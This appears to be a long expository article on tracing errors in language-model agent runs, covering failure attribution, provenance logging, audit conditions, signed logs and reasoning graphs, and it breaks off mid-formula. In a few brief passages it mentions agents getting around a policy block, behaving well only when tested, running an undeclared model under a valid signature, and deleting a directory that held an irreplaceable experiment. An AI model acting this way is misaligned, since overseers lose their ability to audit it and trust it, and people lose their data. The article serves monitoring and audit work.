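# Tracing errors in language-model reasoning back to steps, sources and agents

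## What tracing an error through an agent's reasoning involves

Error tracing in systems built on language models means working back from a bad result to the step where the work went wrong, then to the document or tool output behind that step, and then to whoever is responsible for it. Researchers call parts of this work failure attribution, trace diagnosis or provenance tracking. It most resembles debugging ordinary software, where a programmer reads a record of a program's execution to find the fault. But Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a conventional program throws an exception at the point of failure, while a language-model agent can fail silently, and the consequences may only show many steps later.

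### Agents, steps and artifacts

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a goal, reasons in writing about what to do next, calls a tool (such as a search engine, database or command line), reads the result, and repeats these steps until it declares the task finished. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents with different roles, which pass messages to one another. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, this design arose because, on a large task, the skills a single agent would need start to conflict in its instructions and compete for space in the text it can process at once. Dividing the task also allows errors to spread, since an invented fact or a misrouted message from one agent becomes the next agent's input.

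A step is one recorded action of an agent or one unit of its written reasoning: a claim, a message, a tool call or a decision. The trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in one run. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) write it as $\tau = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, where each step $x_i = (a_i, u_i)$ pairs the agent that acted with what it did or produced. Studies divide the record into steps differently, so their step numbers can't be compared directly. In *Failure as a Process*, for example, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count each turn of an agent as one step, even if it contains several claims.

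Steps also draw on information they did not produce, such as documents, database entries, tool outputs and stored memories. These are called knowledge artifacts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on agent records in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, and they insist on separating what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A log of everything the agent read therefore does not show whether the reading justified the conclusion.

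### A constructed example

In the following constructed example, a customer wants a price for 120 units, and a team of agents works it out.

| Step | Agent | What the agent does | Draws on | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | planner | splits the task | the request | sound |
| s2 | retriever | takes a unit price of 40 | a superseded price list (the current list says 45) | wrong |
| s3 | retriever | fetches the discount rule: 10% from 100 units | the discount rules | sound |
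| s4 | retriever | fetches delivery times | the delivery table | sound, but the answer never uses it |
| s5 | analyst | misreads the rule and says that no discount applies | s3 | wrong |
| s6 | calculator | computes 120 × 40 = 4,800 | s2, s5 | sound arithmetic on false inputs |
| s7 | checker | passes the result, though its duty covers sources as well as arithmetic | s6 | wrong |
| s8 | writer | reports 4,800 | s7 | repeats a false number |

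The right answer is 120 × 45 × 0.9 = 4,860. In the graph below, an arrow runs from each step or artifact to the step that relied on it.

```
            [old price list]
                   |
                   v
        +-------> s2 ---------------+
        |                           |
        |   [discount rules]        v
        |          |               s6 ----> s7 ----> s8 ----> 4,800
        |          v                ^
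s1 -----+-------> s3 ----> s5 ------+
        |
        |   [delivery table]
        |          |
        |          v
        +-------> s4        (no later step uses it)
```

The reported total is only 60 too low, a little over 1%, because the two mistakes partly cancel out. The old price lowers the total and the missing discount raises it.

### Why the answer does not show where the fault lies

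Nothing in the figure 4,800 points to a price list. Real runs are longer, and many steps can separate a mistake from its first visible sign. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents, collected from May 2025 onward with seven models. The median run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error, the one annotators judged in hindsight to have settled the outcome, came at step 7. Among runs that showed any outward sign of trouble, the median first sign came around step 16. In one case, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23.

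Mistakes can also come later. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service and software runs in which the agent first spends many steps gathering information. The critical error in these runs was often in the middle or later. Position is therefore a poor guide to finding the critical error, at least across different kinds of task.

One mistake also tends to lead to others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used step-by-step labels of agent runs. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that gap may come from hard tasks, on which wrong steps would cluster even if none of them led to another. But a second measure also suggests that mistakes lead to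 more mistakes. A language-model judge classed each mistake as either fresh or a consequence of an earlier one, and the fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. (Two such judges agreed on this classification with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this amplification as a working hypothesis, which seems about right. The final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined in these two domains, which makes it harder to trace an error by starting from the end of a run.

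Reading from the start and stopping at the first mistake is no safer, because many mistakes don't make the run fail. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Qi, Yin and colleagues counted 381 wrong steps in 50 failed runs, with one critical step per run. Of the remaining 331, the agent later repaired 205 (61.9%), while 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end. The other 22 (6.6%) were never repaired but did no harm. For example, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later step depended on the count. A wrong delivery time at s4 would be an error of this kind.

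These shares are rough because they depend on three annotators' judgments of what later steps relied on, and the annotators agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.378). The paper also reports that only unanimous labels were kept, yet all 331 errors have one, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement. Still, the shares would have to be far off for repaired errors to be rare.

One of their worked cases, a run of 49 steps, shows how misleading the end of a record can be. A customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking and consider an upgrade within a $200 budget. At step 9 the agent ignores the customer's preferred hours when it searches for flights, but finds a suitable one anyway. From step 13 it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires one cabin class throughout a reservation.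 The booking system then charges for the higher class on both flights, the payment fails, and the agent spends most of its remaining steps on other ways to pay before it hands the customer to a human. The human annotators chose step 25 as the error, though someone who read only the last dozen steps would conclude that payment was the problem.

A right answer does not prove sound work either. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes research agents that reached the correct answer from evidence that did not support it. In the pricing run, if the superseded list had said 40.50 instead of 40, the two mistakes would have cancelled exactly and the writer would have reported the correct figure, 4,860.

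### Wrong steps, inherited errors and causes

People use "error" for a mistaken step, a false output or the thing to blame, which are not always the same. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reserve "failure" for the bad outcome and "anomaly" for an irregularity that plays no part in it. The needless lookup at s4 would be an anomaly. They use "error" for something that contributed to the failure, and sort errors by whether they start the problem, pass it on or make it worse.

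A wrong step is one where the agent itself made a mistake. Under Rahman and colleagues' strict test, the step must commit the agent to something, be wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The analyst at s5 clearly qualifies, because it misread a correct rule that was available to it. Such failures seem common. *PIVOT* (2026), which works backward from wrong answers to improve agents' plans, found that ignored information was a more frequent problem than missing information, and Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to agents that ignored, forgot or misread what they needed. The retriever at s2 is a less clear case. If nothing marked the price list as superseded, choosing it was reasonable on the evidence, and the fault lies with the list or with whoever left it there.

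An inherited error is one that a step takes from an earlier step. The calculator at s6 multiplied correctly, and its output is false only because its inputs were. Liao and colleagues call such a step a carrier. A better calculator would have produced the same false number. The checker at s7 also inherited that number, but it was supposed to check the sources and did not catch the problem, so it added a mistake of its own.

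The cause is the wrong step that made the difference to the outcome. By the most common definition, it is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, though *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for one, instead uses the point at which failure became inevitable. Yang and colleagues ask whether repairing each error alone would prevent or substantially reduce the failure. In the pricing run, repairing either error alone makes the total less accurate unless the checker steps in. Correcting only the price gives 120 × 45 = 5,400, and correcting only the discount gives 120 × 40 × 0.9 = 4,320. Each of these is 540 away from the right answer, nine times as far off as the original total.

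The example is simpler than real runs, but it is not a rare case. The harder level of *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use several tools in parallel, consists of runs in which several errors coexist and build up. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure accumulated gradually, with no single turning point. A method that has to pick one step will still pick one in runs like these, whether or not that step was decisive.

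### The jobs, and the people who need them done

Tracing the pricing run from the reported 4,800 back to its origins takes seven jobs.

1. Record the run in enough detail to show which price list the retriever opened.
2. Build a graph of what relied on what, from which an investigator can cut out the part that fed the answer (the backward slice, which here drops s4).
3. Check intermediate outputs against conditions that they ought to meet, for instance that every price comes from the current list.
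4. Choose a rule for deciding which of the faulty steps counts as the cause.
5. Locate that step in a run that nobody has labelled, a job at which even the best general-purpose models still fail more often than not on long runs.
6. Trace the faulty step to its sources, and find out how a superseded list came to be among them.
7. Assign responsibility among the agents, and among the people and organisations behind them.

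People can trace an error by hand, but it is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could find the responsible agent and step instead, because doing so by hand takes so much effort.

Developers trace errors to find something they can fix to keep the failure from recurring, and blame matters little to them. In the pricing run, they might well start with the checker. Although it introduced neither false input, a checker that did its whole job would catch both, along with the next bad source.

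An auditor asks different questions, which *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. For s7, the auditor would ask whether a rule required the checker to open the price list, and whether the log shows that it did. An auditor would need the answers even if the mistakes had cancelled out and the customer had received the right price. Context can also change the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt. If the log records only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent acted normally or got around the rule.

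The person harmed by an agent's error may never see the log. In another version of the same case, an agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed something it should not have. The customer whose details were in that email cares less about which step failed than about which information got out and who will answer for it. Finding that out means following the responsibility chain, which runs from the person who gave the task through every agent, tool and service to the action. Harm can also occur in a run that counts as a success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

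## Recording a run so that it can be traced

An investigator tracing the 4,800 can only work with what the system saved while it ran. The simplest record keeps just the messages the agents produced. For s5, that would preserve the analyst's claim that no discount applies, but not the discount rule as the analyst received it. Nobody could then tell whether the analyst misread the rule or received a copy with the crucial line missing, so a developer wouldn't know whether to fix the analyst or the retriever.

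### What to log at each step

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* lists fields to log and tests how much they matter. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, stores each run as one structured file, with information about the whole run followed by an entry for each step. The table shows these fields for the pricing run.

| Part of the record | Fields | What they would hold in the pricing run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | task identifier and instruction | the request for a price for 120 units |
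| Whole run | system name, design documents and code | the order in which the agents work |
| Whole run | list of agents, their prompts and tools | the checker's duty to cover sources as well as arithmetic |
| Step input | step number, agent, complete input | the discount rule as the analyst received it |
| Step output | text produced | "no discount applies" |
| Step output | tool log: name, arguments, result, status | which price list the retriever opened |

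To collect all this, the researchers placed a small program between the agents and the language model. It passed on every request and saved the request, the response and any tool results that passed through it, so the agents' code did not have to change. The program would miss the results of a tool that never reach the model, so that tool would need separate logging.

Of 380 runs on public benchmark tasks, 220 failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, accounted for 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, a fixed team under a coordinating agent, accounted for 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, accounted for 44. Three people experienced in building such systems identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. Before they discussed the doubtful cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's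 alpha, which is interpreted like kappa).

The researchers then hid parts of the record from an automated investigator, a GPT-4o agent that could open individual steps and had the right answer or the test results. In the table below, agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the investigator named the same agent as the annotators, and step accuracy is the share in which it named exactly the same step.

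| What the investigator could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No information about the run as a whole | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No step inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

With the full record, the investigator found the right step in about 66 of the 220 runs (0.30), against about 37 (0.17) with outputs alone, a fall of about 43%. The paper's discussion of this test gives the drop as 76%, which is actually the approximate gain from 0.17 to 0.30. A simpler method that gave GPT-4o the whole record at once lost a similar share, falling from 0.28 to 0.16.

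Inputs made the larger difference to step accuracy, which fits the case of s5. An output shows what an agent concluded, but the investigator needs the input to determine whether a mistake was the agent's own. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might infer more of the missing inputs from later events, but there are probably some that no reader could recover. The researchers also reviewed the 184 failures in an earlier benchmark that recorded only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

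### Linking data to the steps that made it

A list of steps gives their order, but to trace the 4,800 back to a price list, an investigator also needs links between each piece of data and the step that produced it. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for such links. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts PROV to systems built on language models.

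PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a price list or a computed total. An activity is something that happened, such as a lookup or a calculation. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the term covers the employee who maintains the price lists as well as language-model agents.

A few relations connect them. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. An entity *wasAttributedTo* an agent, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith* one. One activity *wasInformedBy* another if it drew on something the other produced, which is useful when the log does not name the thing that passed between them. All of these point backwards in time, from a result to what it came from. (The graph of the pricing run has its arrows the other way round, in the direction the information flowed.)

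PROV has no classes for prompts or model calls, so Souza and colleagues added them. They define a language-model agent as a kind of PROV agent. Each model call is an activity that used a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generated a response. The response is attributed to the agent. Running a tool is a separate activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. Ordinary computing tasks go into the same graph, along with data on where each task ran and how much of the machine's resources it used. To turn on logging, a programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool and wraps the model in a recording layer.

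The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, and a physics simulation on a supercomputer predicts how different settings would affect later layers. Another program scores the options. An agent running GPT-4o then chooses among them, taking its earlier choices into account, so a bad choice at one layer can influence every layer after it, and a print can have thousands of layers.

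Souza and colleagues show five queries the graph can answer. One starts from a surprising choice at layer 2 and retrieves the prompt and response behind it. Another starts from a faulty choice and traces it back through the simulation to the sensor data, then forward to every later result the choice affected. Someone has to notice the surprising or faulty choice before running either query. The graph then shows where to look for the reason, but a person or another program still has to judge which step was wrong.

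The evaluation was a demonstration, which the paper calls preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The paper does not measure how complete the records were, how much the logging slowed the work, or whether it helped anyone find errors faster. It does show that one graph can hold an agent's decisions and the physical data around them.

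### One step as a provenance record

In this form, the record of s2 could look as follows. It contains two activities because the model first decides to look up a price and a tool then looks it up.

```
price-list-v6   entity     file opened by the lookup; fingerprint 7c1e...
prompt-s2       entity     full text the model received
model-s2        entity     name, provider, version, settings
response-s2     entity     request to look up the price in price-list-v6
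unit-price      entity     40
call-s2         activity   model call, 10:02:11 to 10:02:13
lookup-s2       activity   tool run, 10:02:14, status: success
retriever       agent      language-model agent

call-s2         used                prompt-s2
call-s2         used                model-s2
response-s2     wasGeneratedBy      call-s2
response-s2     wasAttributedTo     retriever
lookup-s2       wasInformedBy       call-s2
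lookup-s2       wasAssociatedWith   retriever
lookup-s2       used                price-list-v6
unit-price      wasGeneratedBy      lookup-s2
unit-price      wasAttributedTo     retriever
```

The record of s6 would add that the calculation used `unit-price`, which connects the 4,800 to the old list.

The version number and fingerprint let an investigator check whether a file has changed since the run. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the contents changes the code. If the log held only the name "price list", and someone had since replaced the file with the current one, an investigator would open it, find 45, and wrongly conclude that the retriever had misread the price.

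The record still doesn't show that version 6 was out of date, so the investigator also needs the history of the price list. To judge whether the retriever should have detected the problem, the investigator can check `prompt-s2`, which shows whether the retriever had both versions with their dates or only version 6.

### What an audit requires of the log

A developer can sometimes make up for a gap in the log by running the system again. That doesn't help an auditor much, because another run may go differently and the auditor has to establish what happened in this one. Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

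$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

whose parts answer, in order, the auditor's questions about action, context, compliance, responsibility and evidence. Each part depends on one of five conditions:

- *Action recoverability*: the log holds every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log entry for a database call without the query or the result doesn't meet this condition.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the log also shows retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. If an approval is missing, either nobody gave it or nobody recorded it, and the log may need markers for the start and end of each phase to tell these apart.
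- *Policy checkability*: the log has the fields that the rules refer to.
- *Responsibility attribution*: each action leads back through tools and agents to whoever gave the task.
- *Evidence integrity*: nobody can change the log unnoticed.

None of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed met all five conditions, and lifecycle coverage and integrity were the most neglected. They argue that an audit needs all five, which seems right, since each can fail while the others hold. It is less certain that the five are enough, because the paper contains no formal proof and no deployed system has yet gone through a complete audit based on them.

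They also prove a small result about policy checkability, for rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Let $F_\pi$ be the fields needed to decide rule $\pi$, and $S_\pi$ the steps that could supply them. Let $\hat F(s; L)$ be the fields that the log $L$ preserves about step $s$. Then

$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is missing from } \hat F(s; L) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi, \quad \pi(L) = \bot,$$

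where $\bot$ means that the log cannot settle whether the system complied. Suppose the company requires every price to come from the list in force on the day of the quote. If its log format has no field for the version of a document, and no other entry gives it away, this rule is undecidable for every quote the company has ever issued. Logging more events in the same format would not help.

As Nian and colleagues acknowledge, this is a simple result that follows almost directly from their definition of a needed field. But it is a good reason to write down the rules before designing the log. The checker's duty at s7 is another example. To show that the checker never opened the price list, the auditor needs a log known to include every file the checker opened. Otherwise, the checker could have opened the list without the log recording it.

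### Protecting the log, and the limits of a signature

The same paper grades the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | append-only | nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprint protects their contents |
| 2 | hash-chained | each entry is tied to the one before it, so a change breaks the later links |
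| 3 | signed | outsiders can verify the log without relying on the system that wrote it |

At level 2, the fingerprint of entry $r_i$ is computed from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it: $h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$. If someone later changes the 40 in the record of s2, the fingerprints from there on no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute them all. Signatures prevent this unless that person also holds the signing key. They have to be there from the start, because a signature added a week later cannot show that nobody altered the log in the meantime.

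This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against policy before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so nobody would notice the difference. However, Nian and colleagues were testing their own tool, and the figures cover only checks on tool calls. Aegis also records only part of the responsibility chain: which agent made a call, but not always who delegated the work to that agent.

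A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the sender produced the content. Zhou (2026) writes in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a preprint from a technology company, that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity". A compromised agent with a valid key can run a different model from the one it declared and still give the output a genuine signature.

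Zhou discusses several ways to check the computation itself. Special hardware can certify which program ran, but most providers of language models don't offer it. A cryptographic proof can also cover the whole model computation, but it takes around 120 seconds per interaction. The least demanding way is to replay a single model call with the recorded input and settings, and compare the outputs. This works only for models that give nearly the same output each time. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated outputs scored 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5.

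If an agent passes $n$ such replays, the share of its calls on which it would fail is, with confidence $1-\alpha$, at most

$$\epsilon = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

If fifty replayed calls all pass, the agent's failure rate is at most about 9%, at 99% confidence. This bound assumes that the replayed calls are a random sample of the agent's real work. It would not hold for an agent that can recognise a test and behaves well only during tests.

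Zhou also shows that one unverifiable agent weakens the whole chain after it. If the analyst's computation cannot be checked, a replay can still confirm that the calculator correctly processed the analyst's message, but not that the message came from the model the analyst was supposed to run.

Even a complete set of checks would not remove the pricing error. The calculator's arithmetic was correct, and replaying s5 might well reproduce the analyst's misreading, which would confirm only that the log is genuine.

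### A common vocabulary for logs

TraceElephant and PROV-AGENT each have their own format. When a system's agents come from different suppliers, an investigator would prefer a common one. The main candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of running software. In OpenTelemetry, the record of one timed operation is called a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls and agent operations, with additions for particular providers and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each model call one span, named after the operation and the model.

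The conventions are unfinished, and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Several of these changes help with tracing. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, which happens at s2. Other changes break older tools. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search written for earlier logs would miss newer ones.

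The project has since moved this work to a separate repository and no longer maintains the old pages, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, dates the move to June 2026. As of 21 August, the new repository was still labeled "Development" and had no official release. A team that adopts the conventions now should probably save the version number with every log, or it may be unable to read its records later.

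Common names are also not enough to trace an error, because spans are nested only by which operation called which. The calculator did not call the retriever, so nesting alone would not connect s6 to the price from s2.

### Storage and privacy

Complete inputs take up space because each model call usually receives the whole conversation so far. If every step adds about $k$ words, saving all the inputs of a run with $n$ calls takes about

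$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

words. The Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant averaged 29 model calls, which would mean storing about fifteen times as much text as the conversation contains. A system can avoid most of this by saving each message once and noting which messages each call received. It then also has to note anything it shortened or summarised on the way, since that is where a line about a discount could disappear.

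Writing a log to storage involves a trade-off between speed and safety. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind PROV-AGENT, which collects entries in memory and sends them in batches to avoid slowing down the scientific computing. If a machine crashes, the entries still in memory are likely to be lost, and they may be the ones that would explain the crash. Aegis instead intercepts every tool call. For a payment or a deletion, a delay of a few milliseconds is worth accepting to have a record even if the run breaks off.

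The choice of database depends on the questions people will ask. Souza and colleagues support one database for filtering and totals, another for very frequent writes, and a graph database for following links over many steps, which is mostly what tracing an error involves.

Privacy is harder to settle, because a log good enough for an audit contains prompts, customer records and database query results, while data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive fields, restricting access, or storing fingerprints of the contents instead of the contents themselves. Their paper does not establish which of these would still leave a log good enough for an audit.

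Their result on missing fields shows why this is difficult. The rule about current price lists can still be checked if the customer's name is removed from the pricing log, unless some customers are entitled to special prices, which makes the rule undecidable. Zhou's log stores only fingerprints of the messages. These can prove that a document is the one the agent used, but only if somebody kept the document. Fingerprints also may not hide data that has few possible values, since anyone can compute the fingerprint of every possible phone number, for example, and look for a match.

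TraceElephant avoided most of the problem by using public tasks and a browser without personal data. File paths and possible personal identifiers were filtered out, and every run was inspected by hand before release. A company with thousands of real customer conversations a day couldn't inspect them all by hand.

### Logging dependencies or inferring them later

Most logs record what each step did but not what it relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a graph format that labels every dependency by how it is known. A dependency is *observed* if the ordinary trace shows it, as when the retriever's tool log names the file it opened. It is *declared* if developers have added logging for reads and writes that the trace would otherwise omit. For example, they could name the calculator's two inputs, price and discount, and log which step supplied each. All other dependencies are *inferred* under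 some assumption.

The crudest assumption is that every step used all the steps before it. A run of $n$ steps then has $n(n-1)/2$ links. The pricing run would have 28, but its real graph has only 8 links between steps. The backward slice from the answer would include every earlier step, even the delivery lookup at s4, and the investigator would learn only the order of events from the graph.

Zhao compared this with links recovered from six collections of recorded runs, mostly coding and database tasks. The typical run in each collection had between 0.1% and 1.8% as many links as the crude assumption would give it. The true number of links is unknown. Even an observed link shows only that two steps touched the same file or record, and no large collection of agent runs has labels for what each step relied on. In one collection, the trace did not show which of several database reads a later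 change was based on, so Zhao linked the change to all of them.

Zhao then tested whether the recovered links helped predict which runs had failed. In three of the six collections, predictions from a few summary statistics about the links beat a simple prediction from the size of the run, by 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14 in ROC-AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But when Zhao rewired the links at random, keeping only the number of earlier steps that each step depended on, the predictions were about as good, with an average difference of 0.0003 in favour of the rewired links.

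So the test gave no evidence that the recovered links pointed to the right steps. The test was narrow, because two of the four summary figures could not change under the rewiring and because predicting failure is a different task from tracing it. Still, a graph can look plausible and even help with predictions when many of its links are wrong, and an investigator who follows the link from s6 to s2 needs that particular link to be correct. All the links Zhao tested were observed, so the experiment does not show how much better declared links would be.

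It therefore makes sense to declare dependencies at run time wherever a program passes data from one step to another, because the program has the information then and a later reader of the log would have to guess. Declaring them takes extra work on each tool, and Zhao warns that the additional logs can contain sensitive data.

Declared links also don't cover what happens inside a model call. A log can show that the discount rule, the customer's request and a page of instructions were all in the analyst's prompt, but not which of them the analyst relied on when it concluded that no discount applied. The investigator has to look for that in the analyst's written reasoning.

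## Turning written reasoning into a graph of steps

Large reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer, often try an idea, question it, drop it and return to it later. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) counted about 456 steps per problem when one such model, QwQ-32B, worked through a mathematics competition. An investigator can turn the text into a graph to find out which of those steps the answer depends on.

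### From text to graph

Suppose the analyst in the pricing run wrote seven sentences at s5 before reporting that no discount applies. The message from s3 had given the analyst the quantity and the discount rule. In the table, each sentence is a step, with labels and link types from Lee and colleagues.

| Step | Text | Label | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | I need to see whether this order earns a discount. | planning | message from s3 (proceed) |
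| 5b | The rule gives 10% off from 100 units. | restatement | message from s3 (restate), 5a (execute) |
| 5c | Maybe it covers only returning customers. | assumption | 5b (proceed) |
| 5d | No, it doesn't mention them. | reasoning | 5b (infer), 5c (attack) |
| 5e | It must mean 100 units beyond the first 100, so the threshold is 200. | reasoning | 5b (infer) |
| 5f | The order is for 120 units, which is below 200. | reasoning | message from s3 (infer), 5e (infer) |
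| 5g | So no discount applies. | conclusion | 5f (infer) |

*AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how well models find explanations, divides a text by its numbered steps if the text numbers its own. Otherwise, it treats each inferential move as a step. Lee and colleagues mostly treat a sentence as one step, but split it when its parts do different jobs, as when a model states a result and then says that it should double-check.

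A method that needs less computation is to split the text at cue words such as "However", "Therefore" or "Wait". Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, merging any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next. On 545 texts, 91.5% of the pieces matched the steps that GPT-5 Mini found, and nearly all the others were too long. This rule would divide the analyst's short text into only one or two steps, too few to separate the mistake at 5e from the sound statements around it.

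**Labelling the steps.** ReasoningFlow has eight labels. The main ones are planning, reasoning and reflection (an opinion about an earlier step, such as "this seems off"). The other five are fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion. Outside text, such as retrieved documents and tool results, counts as context, which is how knowledge artifacts enter the graph. The labels keep a checker from looking for errors in the wrong places. For example, a plan can't be false in the way a calculation can, and assuming something in order to disprove it is not a mistake.

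**Drawing the links.** Each link runs from an earlier step to a later one and has one of 14 types.

| Purpose | Link types |
|---|---|
| deriving content | infer, execute (a plan), restate, elaborate (a fact), exemplify |
| planning | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| reflecting | positive, negative, uncertain |
| comparing claims | support, attack |

The links into a step should be complete, meaning that the earlier steps they come from are enough to judge whether that step is right. They should also be minimal, so that removing any link would make the set incomplete. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, uses much the same test in a prompt that tells GPT-5 to name the earlier steps that make the next one fully checkable.

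In the analyst's text, steps 5f and 5g pass this test, but 5e doesn't, because there is nothing in the rule about a first 100 units. Either the analyst made a mistake, or it relied on something missing from the graph, such as a company policy in its instructions. The investigator can look for such a policy in the saved input.

The last operation, the backward slice, extracts what supports the answer. It works the same way on the seven sentences as on the whole pricing run.

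### The backward slice

The idea comes from software debugging. In 1981, Mark Weiser described program slicing, which takes a variable at some point in a program and finds all the statements that could affect its value there. His method used only the program's source code. Later researchers developed dynamic slicing, which works on the record of one execution, so it is closer to tracing an agent's run.

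In a graph with steps and artifacts as nodes, the backward slice $B(v)$ of a node $v$ contains $v$ itself and everything from which a chain of arrows leads to $v$:

$$B(v) = \{v\} \cup \{u : u \to \dots \to v\}.$$

A short program can find it:

```
keep  = {output}
queue = [output]
while queue is not empty:
    v = take the first node from queue
    for every arrow u -> v:
        if u is not in keep:
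            add u to keep and to the end of queue
```

Starting from s8, the program goes through the pricing run like this:

| Node taken from the queue | Newly kept |
|---|---|
| s8 | s7 |
| s7 | s6 |
| s6 | s2, s5 |
| s2 | s1, old price list |
| s5 | s3 |
| s1 | nothing |
| old price list | nothing |
| s3 | discount rules (s1 is already in) |
| discount rules | nothing |

The slice keeps both mistakes that made the total wrong, s2 and s5, and drops s4 along with the delivery table. Within s5, a slice from 5g keeps 5a, 5b, 5e and 5f, and drops the detour about returning customers. The program handles each node and each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on very long records. *AgentTrace* (2026) runs the same kind of search on the logs of multi-agent systems.

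To find the premises of an answer, the program should skip "attack" links. If the analyst had noticed its mistake and corrected it, an attack link would run from the wrong claim to the correction. A program that followed every link backwards would then include the retracted claim in the slice, even though the answer no longer depended on it.

A slice also contains only what the run used. It leaves out the current price list because no step opened that list. If the retriever had received both lists and ignored the newer one, the newer list would still be left out, like the delivery table, because no arrow would lead from it to the answer. This limitation is serious because *PIVOT* found that ignored information was a more common problem than missing information. An investigator should therefore also check any information that a step in the slice received but that has no arrow into that step.

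### Three ways to get the graph

One way is to have the model write its reasoning as a graph from the start. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, prompt a model to write each step as a sub-question and its result. A simple program then extracts the graph, which they use to score how reliable each step is. However, the model writes the links itself and may not have used them in its reasoning.

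*π-CoT* (2025) avoids part of this problem. It turns a question into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language, and answers one sub-query at a time:

$$S_t = f(q_t, S_{t-1}, C),$$

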